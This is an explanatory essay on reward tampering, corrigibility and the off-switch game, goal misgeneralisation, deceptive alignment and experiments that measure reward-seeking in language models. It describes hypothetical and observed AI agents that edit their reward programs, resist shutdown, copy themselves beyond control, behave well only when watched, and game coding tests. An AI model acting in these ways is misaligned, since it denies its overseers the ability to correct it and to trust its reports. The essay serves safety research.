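Hibbard's 2012 paper on model-based utility functions took a different approach to tampering. It proposed that an agent first learn a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then compute its utility from the model. Hibbard compared this to how he cared about his dogs when they were out of sight. He judged from his mental picture of the world that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. A film on television could change what he saw but not his opinion of how the dogs were.

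If z is a possible history of the model's internal states, the utility of the agent's experience h is:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) · u(h, z)

The cleaning robot would estimate the probability of each arrangement of dirt from everything it has seen and done. If it hung a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera, that history would include hanging the photograph, so its model would still represent the floor as dirty.

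Hibbard worked through an example with the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses a hidden variable that can be true or false. It can see two related variables, which follow a pattern with a 1 per cent chance of a break at each step. If the agent falsified what it saw, it would miss the breaks and guess less accurately, so it leaves the box alone. This motive depends on the world being unpredictable, because an agent that had learned the pattern of a perfectly predictable world would no longer need to observe it.

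Hibbard showed this with examples but did not prove it for agents in general. He did prove that, under some common assumptions, such agents will not choose to change their utility functions. His design also requires people to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model. For example, they might specify a utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy", and the agent must then find something in its model that matches. Yudkowsky's objection about examples also applies here, because more than one structure in the model may fit the description.

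Everitt and Hutter found that a utility function can depend entirely on the state of the world and still reward an agent for tampering with its sensors, because the sensors are part of the world. Their example is an agent whose utility is the number its reward sensor would show. The agent maximises this by choosing a state in which the sensor is stuck at 1. Designers therefore have to exclude the sensors from what the agent values, which is difficult if they cannot tell which part of a neural network's internal state represents the sensors.

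The problem is worse for a value learner, because "what my sensor shows" is one of the candidates, and it agrees with every reward the agent receives, accurate or not. This candidate is a version of the proximal hypothesis from Cohen's example with the piece of paper. Everitt and Hutter suggest that a value learner might give such candidates too little initial probability to matter, but they leave this for further research.

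### People as they are now

Hibbard found that the machine in his 2001 proposal could change people to make them easier to please, and a correct model of the world does not prevent this. His new design, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), starts from the problem that a machine needs powerful learning to discover human values, but powerful learning isn't safe until the machine has those values. He addresses this in two stages.

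1. The first agent only learns. Many separate AI systems of human-level ability talk to people on its behalf, while it observes and builds a model that includes each person's values. Its one action is to report the model. Everything it observed happened before the report, so it has no way to make its task easier by changing people.
2. The second agent acts. To score a possible future, it takes the simulated version of each person as they are today, shows that person the future, and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. It then averages the ratings, giving more weight to improvements for people with low ones.

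In the earlier example, the machine could raise a restless woman's satisfaction from 7 to 9 by altering her brain. Under the new design, the woman as she is today rates both the future with the alteration and the one with career help. If the alteration horrifies her and she rates it 0.1, the machine chooses the career help, however content her altered self would be. Hibbard also keeps the list of people whose ratings count fixed, so the machine gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to satisfy.

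The design would require an intimate simulation of everyone alive. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) admitted that it was "collectivist and intrusive" and at odds with his own somewhat libertarian instincts, but he thought competition between powerful AI systems might be more dangerous.

People's values also change. A machine that used the values of 1800 would approve of much that people now find abhorrent. Hibbard's 2015 paper on reward generator corruption describes a dilemma. If the agent scores each action by people's latest values, it has an incentive to change those values. If it scores everything by values from one date, and its designers have instructed it to update that date from time to time, its utility function conflicts with the instruction. An update is a mistake according to the values the agent currently uses, so it may remove the instruction.

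Hibbard chose to score each action by people's values just before it, but to give a score of 0 to any action that made people rate the same events more highly. To detect this, the agent compares how people before and after the action would rate an identical history. Let δₙ be the rating at the nth step after the action minus the rating just before it. Hibbard offered three possible conditions for letting an action keep its score:

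- δₙ is never above 0.
- The sum of δₙ over all the steps is at most 0.
- The sum of n × δₙ is at most 0, so later changes count for more.

Suppose an action makes people harder to please at first but easier to please later, with differences of −2, 0 and +1. The action fails the first condition, passes the second because the differences sum to −1, and fails the third because −2 + 0 + 3 = +1. The choice of condition matters because a patient manipulator would accept a temporary drop in people's ratings for a lasting rise.

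All three conditions would also penalise some changes that most people welcome. A teacher who helps a student to love music makes the student rate the same concert more highly, and so does a machine that rewires the student's brain to enjoy any noise. Comparing the ratings cannot distinguish the two cases, since it measures only the size and direction of the change, not its cause. The design also relies on the agent learning from the scores of past actions which future actions to avoid. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would generalise correctly, and suggested estimating the probability that it would.

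### The costs of each remedy

Everitt and colleagues sorted the remedies by what the agent might tamper with and worked out the assumptions under which each remedy removes the agent's incentive to tamper.

| Target of the tampering | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The program that computes the reward | Score futures with the present reward function | The agent either resists correction or leaves the function open to accidents |
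| The feedback that updates the program | Treat feedback as evidence about the intended reward | Designers must state how feedback relates to what people want |
| The same feedback | Use the reward function people would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy | The agent may ignore a correction that people would not have made in that case |
| The inputs to the program | Reward the agent's whole history of actions and observations | Somebody must recognise success from the history |
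| The same inputs | Reward what the agent believes about the world | The reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly |

The remedies for feedback still leave the agent with a reason to seek more of it. That is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could also get information by forcibly interrogating its user. The last remedy, from Hibbard, depends on the agent continuing to encode its beliefs in the same way. If an agent represents 90 per cent confidence that a room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order of the two numbers, the same reward function will begin to reward a dirty room.

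Designers can combine several of these remedies. Everitt and colleagues argue that, under reasonable assumptions, the resulting agent has no reason to tamper with its reward, however capable it becomes. This is stronger protection than encrypting or isolating the reward program, since they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences. But the agent could still pursue a badly chosen reward without tampering with it.

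### Deferring to people under uncertainty

The idea of treating feedback as evidence is most developed in assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others at the University of California, Berkeley, have promoted. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows its details. The assistant has to infer those details from what the person does. It gains nothing by fooling the person, because its success depends on the true reward and not on anyone's approval.

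Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell used this idea to explain why a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose the cleaning robot is about to empty a storeroom. If the contents are rubbish, emptying it is worth 10 to the staff. If they are records that the staff need, it is worth −10. The robot believes with probability p that they are rubbish, and it has three options:

- It can disable its off switch and empty the room, which has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p).
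- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait, so that a person can switch it off.

If the person always knows what is in the room, the robot removes only rubbish, so waiting is worth 10p. If the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten, waiting is worth 10p − 1.

| Robot's confidence, p | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time |
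|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The robot lets a perfect judge decide whenever it has any doubt, because it learns from being switched off that its plan was bad. It lets a fallible judge decide only when its own confidence, p, is below the judge's reliability, which is 0.9 in this example. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states that this result requires the agent to have well-calibrated uncertainty about its objective and to regard people's interventions as sufficiently rational evidence about that objective.

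An obvious objection is that this deference lasts only while the agent is uncertain. The robot in the example has no reason to leave its switch working once it is 95 per cent sure, and a superintelligent agent might become sure very quickly. One reply is that a confident agent is usually right, so people have little to gain from stopping it. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell showed that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys every order.

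The reply is sound if the agent has a good model of people, but the off switch is most valuable when that model is poor. If none of the agent's hypotheses about what people want is correct, more evidence can make it confident in a wrong one, and it will then treat people's protests as mistakes. Everitt and colleagues explain that ordinary experience cannot correct this, because the agent never observes the true reward. Its designers have to tell it how people's behaviour relates to what they want. A common assumption is that people usually choose what is better for them and make more mistakes when the options are close, but this does not describe people whom the agent has manipulated.

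It is even harder to make an agent defer when it knows more than its user. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a result by Garber and colleagues, who found that private information can lead an agent to resist shutdown even if it shares its user's goals. For instance, the robot may have read a label on the boxes that nobody else has seen. It then has reason to think the person will decide badly, and it will have such reason more often as its advantage in knowledge grows.

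Some researchers have therefore tried to design agents whose deference does not rely on doubt. *The Veto Variable* describes Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent with incomplete preferences, which has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one and so has no reason to interfere with its off switch. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives a small set of utilities that guarantee an agent accepts correction in a one-round off-switch game. He ranks them, so that an agent could put a working off switch above any amount of cleaning. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining such rankings with uncertainty and incomplete preferences. It treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, in which the robot can block its shutdown or cause it. The aim is a robot that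 does neither and still works well while it is on.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert any goal into a version that accepts updates. An agent with the new goal shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, and it neither prevents people from pressing the button nor causes them to. An extension of the method covers any new agents the agent creates. The method addresses the conflict Omohundro identified between keeping a goal and accepting a correction, without requiring the agent to be unsure of anything.

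### An assistance game with real players

For years, researchers had tried assistance games only on toy problems, such as collecting lemons, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled them up to house building in a version of the video game Minecraft. The person knows which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses to build, but the assistant does not. Each block that either player correctly places or removes adds 1 to their shared reward, and each mistake subtracts 1.

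The assistant was first trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and learned to do almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the plan makes many mistakes at first, so it learns most clearly from its rewards to avoid building. AssistanceZero, the method that worked, uses a neural network to predict the reward and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure to plan from these predictions.

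Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses they had not seen in training, with a simulated person who imitates human players:

| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections, as the theory predicts. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others.

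The experiment shows that an agent can plan well while unsure what a person wants, even when the number of possible goals is enormous. It is much weaker evidence about control, because the game has no off switch and the assistant has no advantage in capability that would let it overrule the players. Training also used the finished plan for every practice house to count exactly how many blocks were wrong, and designers will not have an equivalent for human values.

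### From a formula to a trained agent

All of these proposals specify what an agent should maximise, but none explains how to train an agent to maximise it. Everitt and colleagues say they address only outer alignment, which concerns the objective designers use in training. They do not analyse inner alignment, or which objective the trained system ends up with. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the off-switch result assumes an agent already trying to optimise a person's utility, and calls this "a difficult open problem".

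Replacing the reward is trivial for the theoretical agents. AIXI's formula has an explicit term for reward, which Hibbard and Dewey could replace with something else. Engineers can do much the same with a planner like AssistanceZero, which searches for actions that score well on an explicit prediction of reward, although that prediction comes from training. A language model has no explicit term that developers could replace with a utility function. They adjust billions of connections until the model's behaviour scores well, and must then work out from the result what its goals are.

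Suppose developers want a language model that defers to people because it is unsure what they want. They could reward it for asking questions and accepting correction, and it might learn the intended uncertainty. But it might instead learn that graders like questions, and stop asking when it believes no grader is watching.

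## The view that trained agents need not want reward

In the earlier calculations, the cleaning robot edits its scoring program because it maximises reward by definition. A real robot would get its motives from training. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will probably not produce an agent that mainly wants reward.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A robot with this preference would choose a filthy office with a count of ten over a spotless one with a count of zero. An agent can earn a lot of reward without having this preference.

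Turner's argument starts from what reward does to a learner. Someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste of the first bite triggers reward in the brain. The brain then makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. These include the thoughts that it would be fun to see friends, that the shop is nearby, and that a hungry person should lift the slice and bite. Hardly any of them are about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would grow stronger too, and Turner accepts that an agent could come to want reward this way. But he expects most agents to have been thinking about the task instead.

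He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot later works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would only strengthen its tendency to press buttons. Its training has made it interested in rubbish, and pressing the button doesn't move any rubbish. The robot even has a reason to leave the button alone, because if it came to care about buttons, it would stop tidying up.

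### What a policy-gradient update strengthens

Turner later specified that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods that do no planning. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. PPO, the standard algorithm from the Minecraft experiment, is one of them, and REINFORCE is the simplest. Suppose the robot has a preference θₖ for each action k and chooses that action with a probability π(k) proportional to e to the power θₖ. After the robot takes an action and receives a return R, REINFORCE changes every preference:

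- For the action taken, θₖ rises by α · R · (1 − π(k)).
- For every other action, θₖ falls by α · R · π(k).

Here α, the learning rate, sets the size of the change. At the start of each ten-hour shift, the robot decides whether to clean, idle or edit its scoring program, and R is its average reward per hour. As before, cleaning earns 0.8 and idling earns 0. Editing earns nothing in the first hour and 1 in each of the other nine, so its average is 0.9. The table shows the effect of one update from the same starting point, with α = 1.

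| Action | Probability at the start | After a shift of cleaning | After a shift of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50% | 68.6% | 48.4% |
| Idle | 49% | 30.5% | 47.9% |
| Edit | 1% | 0.9% | 3.7% |

If the robot never edits its program in training, no update favours editing, even though editing would bring more reward than cleaning. This is because the formula contains only returns that the robot has received. AIXI, by contrast, would compare 0.8 with 0.9 in advance and edit the program without ever having tried it. If the robot's chance of editing starts at one in a million per shift, it has about a 1 per cent chance of editing at all in 10,000 shifts.

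The last column shows that this protection is fragile, since one shift of editing nearly quadruples the probability of another. Turner advises keeping the button away from an agent until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

The example is also too reassuring because it makes two simplifications. First, it leaves out the average return that most developers subtract from R. With that subtraction, idling through a shift and getting a below-average return slightly raises the probability of every other action, including editing. Second, it treats the preference for each action as separate. In a neural network, the same connections affect many actions, so a robot that earns reward by hiding litter from the camera may become more inclined to fool the program in other ways.

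Textbooks do contain proofs that some reinforcement learning methods learn the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs assume much more thorough exploration than any real agent could manage, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The proofs would imply that if a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, the agent would eventually travel there to take it.

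### Agents that plan

The writer Gwern objected that Turner had picked an unimportant class of algorithms, since a highly capable agent will plan. Gwern's example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess. Its neural network estimates how good each position is, and a search procedure uses these estimates to look many moves ahead. In Gwern's view, the network only stores earlier results, and enough searching corrects its errors. When they are ahead, such programs will give up pieces or territory to make victory more certain, because their reward depends on winning, not on the margin.

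Turner answered that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the network's learned judgement, so the whole system may be aiming at something that has correlated with reward in the past, such as winning. He agreed that an agent optimises reward if it works mainly by explicitly searching for reward. He had already written in his essay that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", but he denied that real training produces anything like AIXI.

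Gwern is right that planning removes the protection in the table, since a planner can choose an action it has never tried. But a planner that pursues high reward need not tamper with the reward. AlphaZero plans in a simulation that includes the board but not the computer it runs on, so none of its plans could change how the game is scored. AlphaZero resembles Schmidhuber's agent, which judges imagined futures with its current reward function.

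A commenter on *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay about when reward-seeking emerges, separated the two questions by describing an agent that Silver and Sutton might build. Its reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and steps. If the agent plans ahead and takes that formula as fixed, it might force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. If it instead plans ahead and treats the formula as a part of the world it can change, it might seize the computer and set its own score. Both outcomes are disastrous, but only in the second does the agent want reward in Turner's sense.

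### Selection for high scores

Another objection is that developers keep whatever scores well, so training must eventually select an agent that cares about its score. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Turner points to evolution, where selection for one thing produced creatures that want other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If reward comes only from reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward.

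This answer works as long as the reward never departs from the task. Suppose a coding agent faces 100 tasks, and the tests for ten of them wrongly reject correct programs. An agent that wants to write correct programs passes 90 sets of tests, while one that wants to pass tests can pass all 100, so training will tend to favour the second. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) states the general principle that a motive gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. The intended motive is therefore at a disadvantage whenever the reward is flawed. The essay adds that many current models probably finish training without learning hacks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

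Ajeya Cotra's Cold Takes essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a powerful model not to aim at its score, because they are claiming to know a particular way in which training consistently falls short of the best-scoring behaviour. Cotra would want to see researchers predict such shortfalls correctly many times before relying on one. The demand is reasonable, though it applies equally to anyone who claims to know that training will find the best-scoring behaviour.

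Language models add a further complication because they have read about reinforcement learning before it begins. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical model that divides a language model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about the grader and those in which it simply does the task. Either approach can eventually earn full reward. Reasoning about the grader takes over if it starts with an advantage, or if it improves fast enough to gain one before the language model gets good at simply doing the task. Training on a wide range of tasks makes this more likely, since reasoning about what the grader rewards may help with both poems and databases, while skill with databases does little for poems. More varied training could therefore produce reward-seeking even in a language model that rarely thought about graders at first.

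The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, and its results come from simulated equations rather than trained language models. A reader also pointed out that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with reward, helps with many tasks too. Still, the hypothesis matters for superintelligence because developers would presumably train such a system on an enormous variety of tasks.

### Turner's defence in 2025

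By 2025 language models were cheating on coding tasks so often that people asked Turner whether reward was the optimisation target after all. In December he answered that they were confusing two behaviours that researchers call reward hacking. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test results into its program. In reward optimisation, a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, such as by overwriting the reward function. His earlier essay had been about reward optimisation, and he thought nearly all the observed cheating was specification gaming.

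He also conceded that reward optimisation was more likely than he had previously thought. In 2022 he had argued that an agent would form other values before it had a concept of reward. Language models have that concept from the start, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward early on. Their training data also includes many stories in which clever AI systems chase reward, and they may come to behave like them. He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce reward optimisation spontaneously. A model would refute this prediction if it chose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and interfered with the signal, without anyone having taught or told it to.

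This defends Turner's 2022 claim, but that claim is narrow. One reader mentioned a model that was supposed to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. The timer is an input to the reward, so Turner's two categories are hard to separate here. Another reader thought that models such as o3 want to "solve the task", but that their idea of solving it is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Such a model could be dangerous without caring about reward for its own sake.

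The essay's strongest point is that nobody can infer an agent's motives from the definition of reinforcement learning. Turner recounts making this point to Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, who had said in a talk that trained agents maximise reward by default. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, accepts the point but still thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. Whether they occur is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test it with experiments on models.

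### Goals that come from elsewhere

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of trained agents competently pursuing a goal other than the one they were rewarded for. The researchers trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a game in which a program generates levels full of obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

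In another of their tests, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In a third test, agents earned reward for opening chests, which needed keys, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They had come to treat collecting keys, originally a means of earning reward, as something like a goal in itself.

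Shah and colleagues found the same kind of failure when an agent ran for longer. In their grid world, agents received +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster, and a shield destroyed any monster that hit it. During training in 25-step episodes, agents almost always had monsters around them. When run for 200 steps, these agents destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes.

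Another of their cases bears directly on Turner's claim. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and it learned to follow a partner that did know. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always went the wrong way. The agent kept following and lost reward at one sphere after another, doing far worse than if it had moved at random. It could see its own past rewards, so an agent good at seeking reward would have tried something else, but this one had learned to follow its partner instead.

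Such failures can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked sums, each with two unknown values that it had to ask for. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?"

All these agents received correct feedback, so the cases count against the view that a good enough reward will produce the right goal. But Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples provide little evidence about how often training goes wrong when nobody intends it to.

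Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question more systematically by training 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 then learned a second. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, running 100 trials for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen before.

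The agents' choices in these unfamiliar mazes were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents had preferred the right colour to the right shape, so designers can't assume that agents will always learn the same feature.

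The order of training mattered too. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features absent from the second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Language models also go through several stages of training, so later rewards may build on earlier motives instead of replacing them. A maze with two objects is very different from a language model, but Brown and Young could predict the agents' preferences fairly accurately from their training histories. This suggests that people might learn to forecast agents' goals instead of discovering them after training.

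It might also be possible to choose training situations that expose a wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that if these situations are rare enough in ordinary training, a policy can come close to the maximum average reward while pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose one training building in a thousand has a dirty tiled kitchen, and a robot that cares only about carpets loses 0.8 of the available reward there. Its average loss is 0.0008. Training never reaches perfection, so it may stop before correcting so small a loss.

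Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy judges a policy by its largest shortfall from the best possible result. An adversary looks for the buildings where the robot's shortfall is largest, and training concentrates on those. It would send the robot that prefers carpet to tiled kitchens until the robot learned to clean them. The researchers prove that if a policy's largest shortfall is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its return is within the same margin of the best possible in any mixture of the situations covered. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind avoided wrong goals more often than ordinary training did, but not always.

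The theorem requires that developers can stage the revealing situations and score them correctly. For a superintelligent agent, the most revealing situation would be a real chance to take control from people. Developers could only simulate that, and the agent might notice that the chance wasn't real.

### Value functions and reward functions

Silver and Sutton propose agents that plan ahead and learn continually from experience. Steven Byrnes, who works on similar agents, argues in reply that such an agent chooses plans using its value function, a learned estimate of future reward, rather than the reward function. Training makes the value function approximate the reward, but the two can differ for plans unlike anything the agent has done before, and an inventive agent will think of many such plans.

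His clearest example is people, whose brains he thinks also run a form of reinforcement learning. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but their value function gives the plan of taking it a low score, and that score determines what they do. Some people also change their own rewards. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so that the reward function gives drinking a low score too.

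The example sounds reassuring because most people approve of avoiding addictive drugs. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine being a programmer who wrote the reward function and expected the agent to follow it. That programmer would see the agent ignore the reward and then alter it to suit the agent's existing values.

An agent normally learns that a plan was bad by getting a low reward, which then corrects its value function. For some plans, this correction comes too late. Suppose the cleaning robot considers locking everyone out of the building for good. Its value function has learned that empty rooms stay clean, so it rates the plan highly. The designers may have included a large penalty for keeping staff from their desks, but the robot will receive the penalty only after it has locked the doors. Byrnes's own examples are an agent that copies itself to computers outside its designers' control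 and one that edits its reward function.

Langosco and colleagues found such a gap between reward and value in a network trained on CoinRun, where the reward was for reaching the coin. PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, and they compared its estimates for images with and without a coin. The coin made no noticeable difference, while being at the end of the level raised the estimate a great deal. The policy had moved even further from the reward and ran right regardless of the value function. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the value function gave its highest estimate to the position just before the wall.

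### The argument for deceptive alignment

These agents showed their wrong goals as soon as the situation changed. A more capable agent might hide its goal. Shah and colleagues imagine two very knowledgeable systems, one that does its task as intended and one that has another goal but knows its designers will shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave perfectly in training, so even a perfect reward would be the same for both. Researchers call the second case deceptive alignment or scheming. If the carpet-loving robot understood its training, it would scrub the tiled kitchen whenever an inspector might be watching and go back to its carpets once nobody could retrain it.

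The argument needs several premises:

1. The agent has an unintended goal that reaches beyond training.
2. It understands that it is in training and that bad behaviour would lead people to change or discard it.
3. It expects good behaviour to preserve its goal and give it a better chance to pursue it later.
4. Training leaves the goal in place while the agent earns its rewards.
5. The agent can tell a real opportunity from a test.

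Language models already have a lot of information about how developers train and test them, so the second premise is the easiest to accept. The first is less secure because, although agents learned unintended goals in the maze and CoinRun experiments, a CoinRun agent's goal is complete when it reaches the end of a level, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

One argument for the first premise is that far more long-term goals than intended motives would lead an agent to behave well in training. This argument has the same gap as Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) proves a related result, assuming that a trained agent learns one of the goals consistent with its training rewards. Such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when a new situation offers the choice. The result applies to real training only as far as that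 assumption is accurate.

*The behavioral selection model* adds that a single long-term goal can motivate good performance on every task, so a network might need fewer connections to represent it than to represent hundreds of separate habits. But it also notes that reasoning from a distant goal to today's task takes time, and training may favour an agent that skips this reasoning. The fourth premise is also in doubt. An agent that does nothing but earn reward for years may lose whatever else it wanted and end up wanting only reward. Brown and Young's results are evidence against this, since early preferences survived later training, but their agents did not know they were in training and so were not protecting those preferences.

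A model's starting point may matter as much as these general tendencies. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model tries first can determine what it learns. A model that begins training with mostly honest strategies may never develop a deceptive one. Byrnes thinks the kindness of today's language models is some evidence about them, because they inherit much of their behaviour from human text. But he expects an agent that learns mostly from its own experience to be indifferent to people and to act kindly only while kindness benefits it, unless someone invents a reward function that makes kindness rewarding in itself.

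Deceptive alignment is also only one of several motives that could produce excellent behaviour in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously similar motives, such as a wish to remain in use. Developers can test for the difference by convincingly offering high reward for something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that they will then try to train this tendency out. An agent that wants to keep its influence refuses, and so does a schemer that recognises the test. The test can therefore catch a reward-seeker, but a refusal does not prove that an agent has the intended values.

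*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that predicting an AI's motives from what training strengthens leaves out what the AI might conclude by reflecting on those motives. This omission could be serious for a superintelligent agent, which might examine its values much more thoroughly than they were examined in training.

### What the view means for designers

Turner concluded that if agents do not maximise their reward functions, designers can stop looking for a function that would be safe to maximise and instead use rewards to build good motives. A flawed score could still build good motives if the agent never learned to exploit the flaws. For example, a robot that wants clean rooms would have no reason to edit its scoring program, even if doing so were easy.

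The same reasoning weakens the case for trusting a good score. Hibbard thought a machine rewarded for human happiness would come to value human happiness. On Turner's view, it would come to value whatever its training happened to strengthen, which might be happiness, the company of people who smile, or the routines that usually please them. Designers would have to find out which, and they could not learn this from good behaviour in training.

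Omohundro's argument about resisting correction also applies here, because the robot's reason for leaving the reward button alone is also a reason to stop its trainer from pressing it. Quintin Pope made this point in a note to Turner's essay. Such resistance protects the robot's values from later mistakes in training if they are the ones its designers intended, but if they are not, the robot will resist the training that could correct them.

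## Do models trained with reinforcement learning pursue or corrupt their reward?

Turner argued that training an agent with rewards does not necessarily make it pursue reward. Experiments on language models have found that some models, at some stages of training, do choose their behaviour based on what they predict the grader will reward. The evidence that models interfere with the reward process itself is harder to interpret, because much of it comes from models that researchers had trained to cheat or given control over their own scores.

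### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to serve its users, as long as the grader rewards what the users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the study that produced the odd-number example, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. If the model is seeking reward, its behaviour should change with that belief.

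Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable because capable models suspect a test. In one trial, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 suspected a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that treat some claim as true. Their documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

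One new belief is not enough. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, to the longer for-loop. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers saw models draw this kind of conclusion in early trials. They therefore set the grader against a second party and trained two copies of each model. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learns the reverse. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as the difference between the copies:

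grader gap = rate of f (G wants f, D wants not-f) − rate of f (G wants not-f, D wants f)

Here f is the feature (such as comprehensions), G is the grader, and D is the opposing party. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 15 per cent, the gap is 75 points. A model that followed users over the grader would have a negative gap, and one that responded to neither would have a gap of about zero.

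A rate that starts near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move, so the researchers compare tasks by converting each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent is 0.41 and a rise from 89 to 99 per cent is 2.50.

They ran the same test on two other matters of taste: the choice of single or double quotation marks, and whether code catches errors or stops at them. The opposing party was the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European Union law called the "Digital Code Clarity Act".

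### What happened as training went on

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap rose between the first checkpoint and the last, whichever party opposed the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between them changed much less. So the model had become more responsive to its grader in particular, not just to anyone with a stated preference.

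The rise was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on longer programming exercises. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably narrowed.

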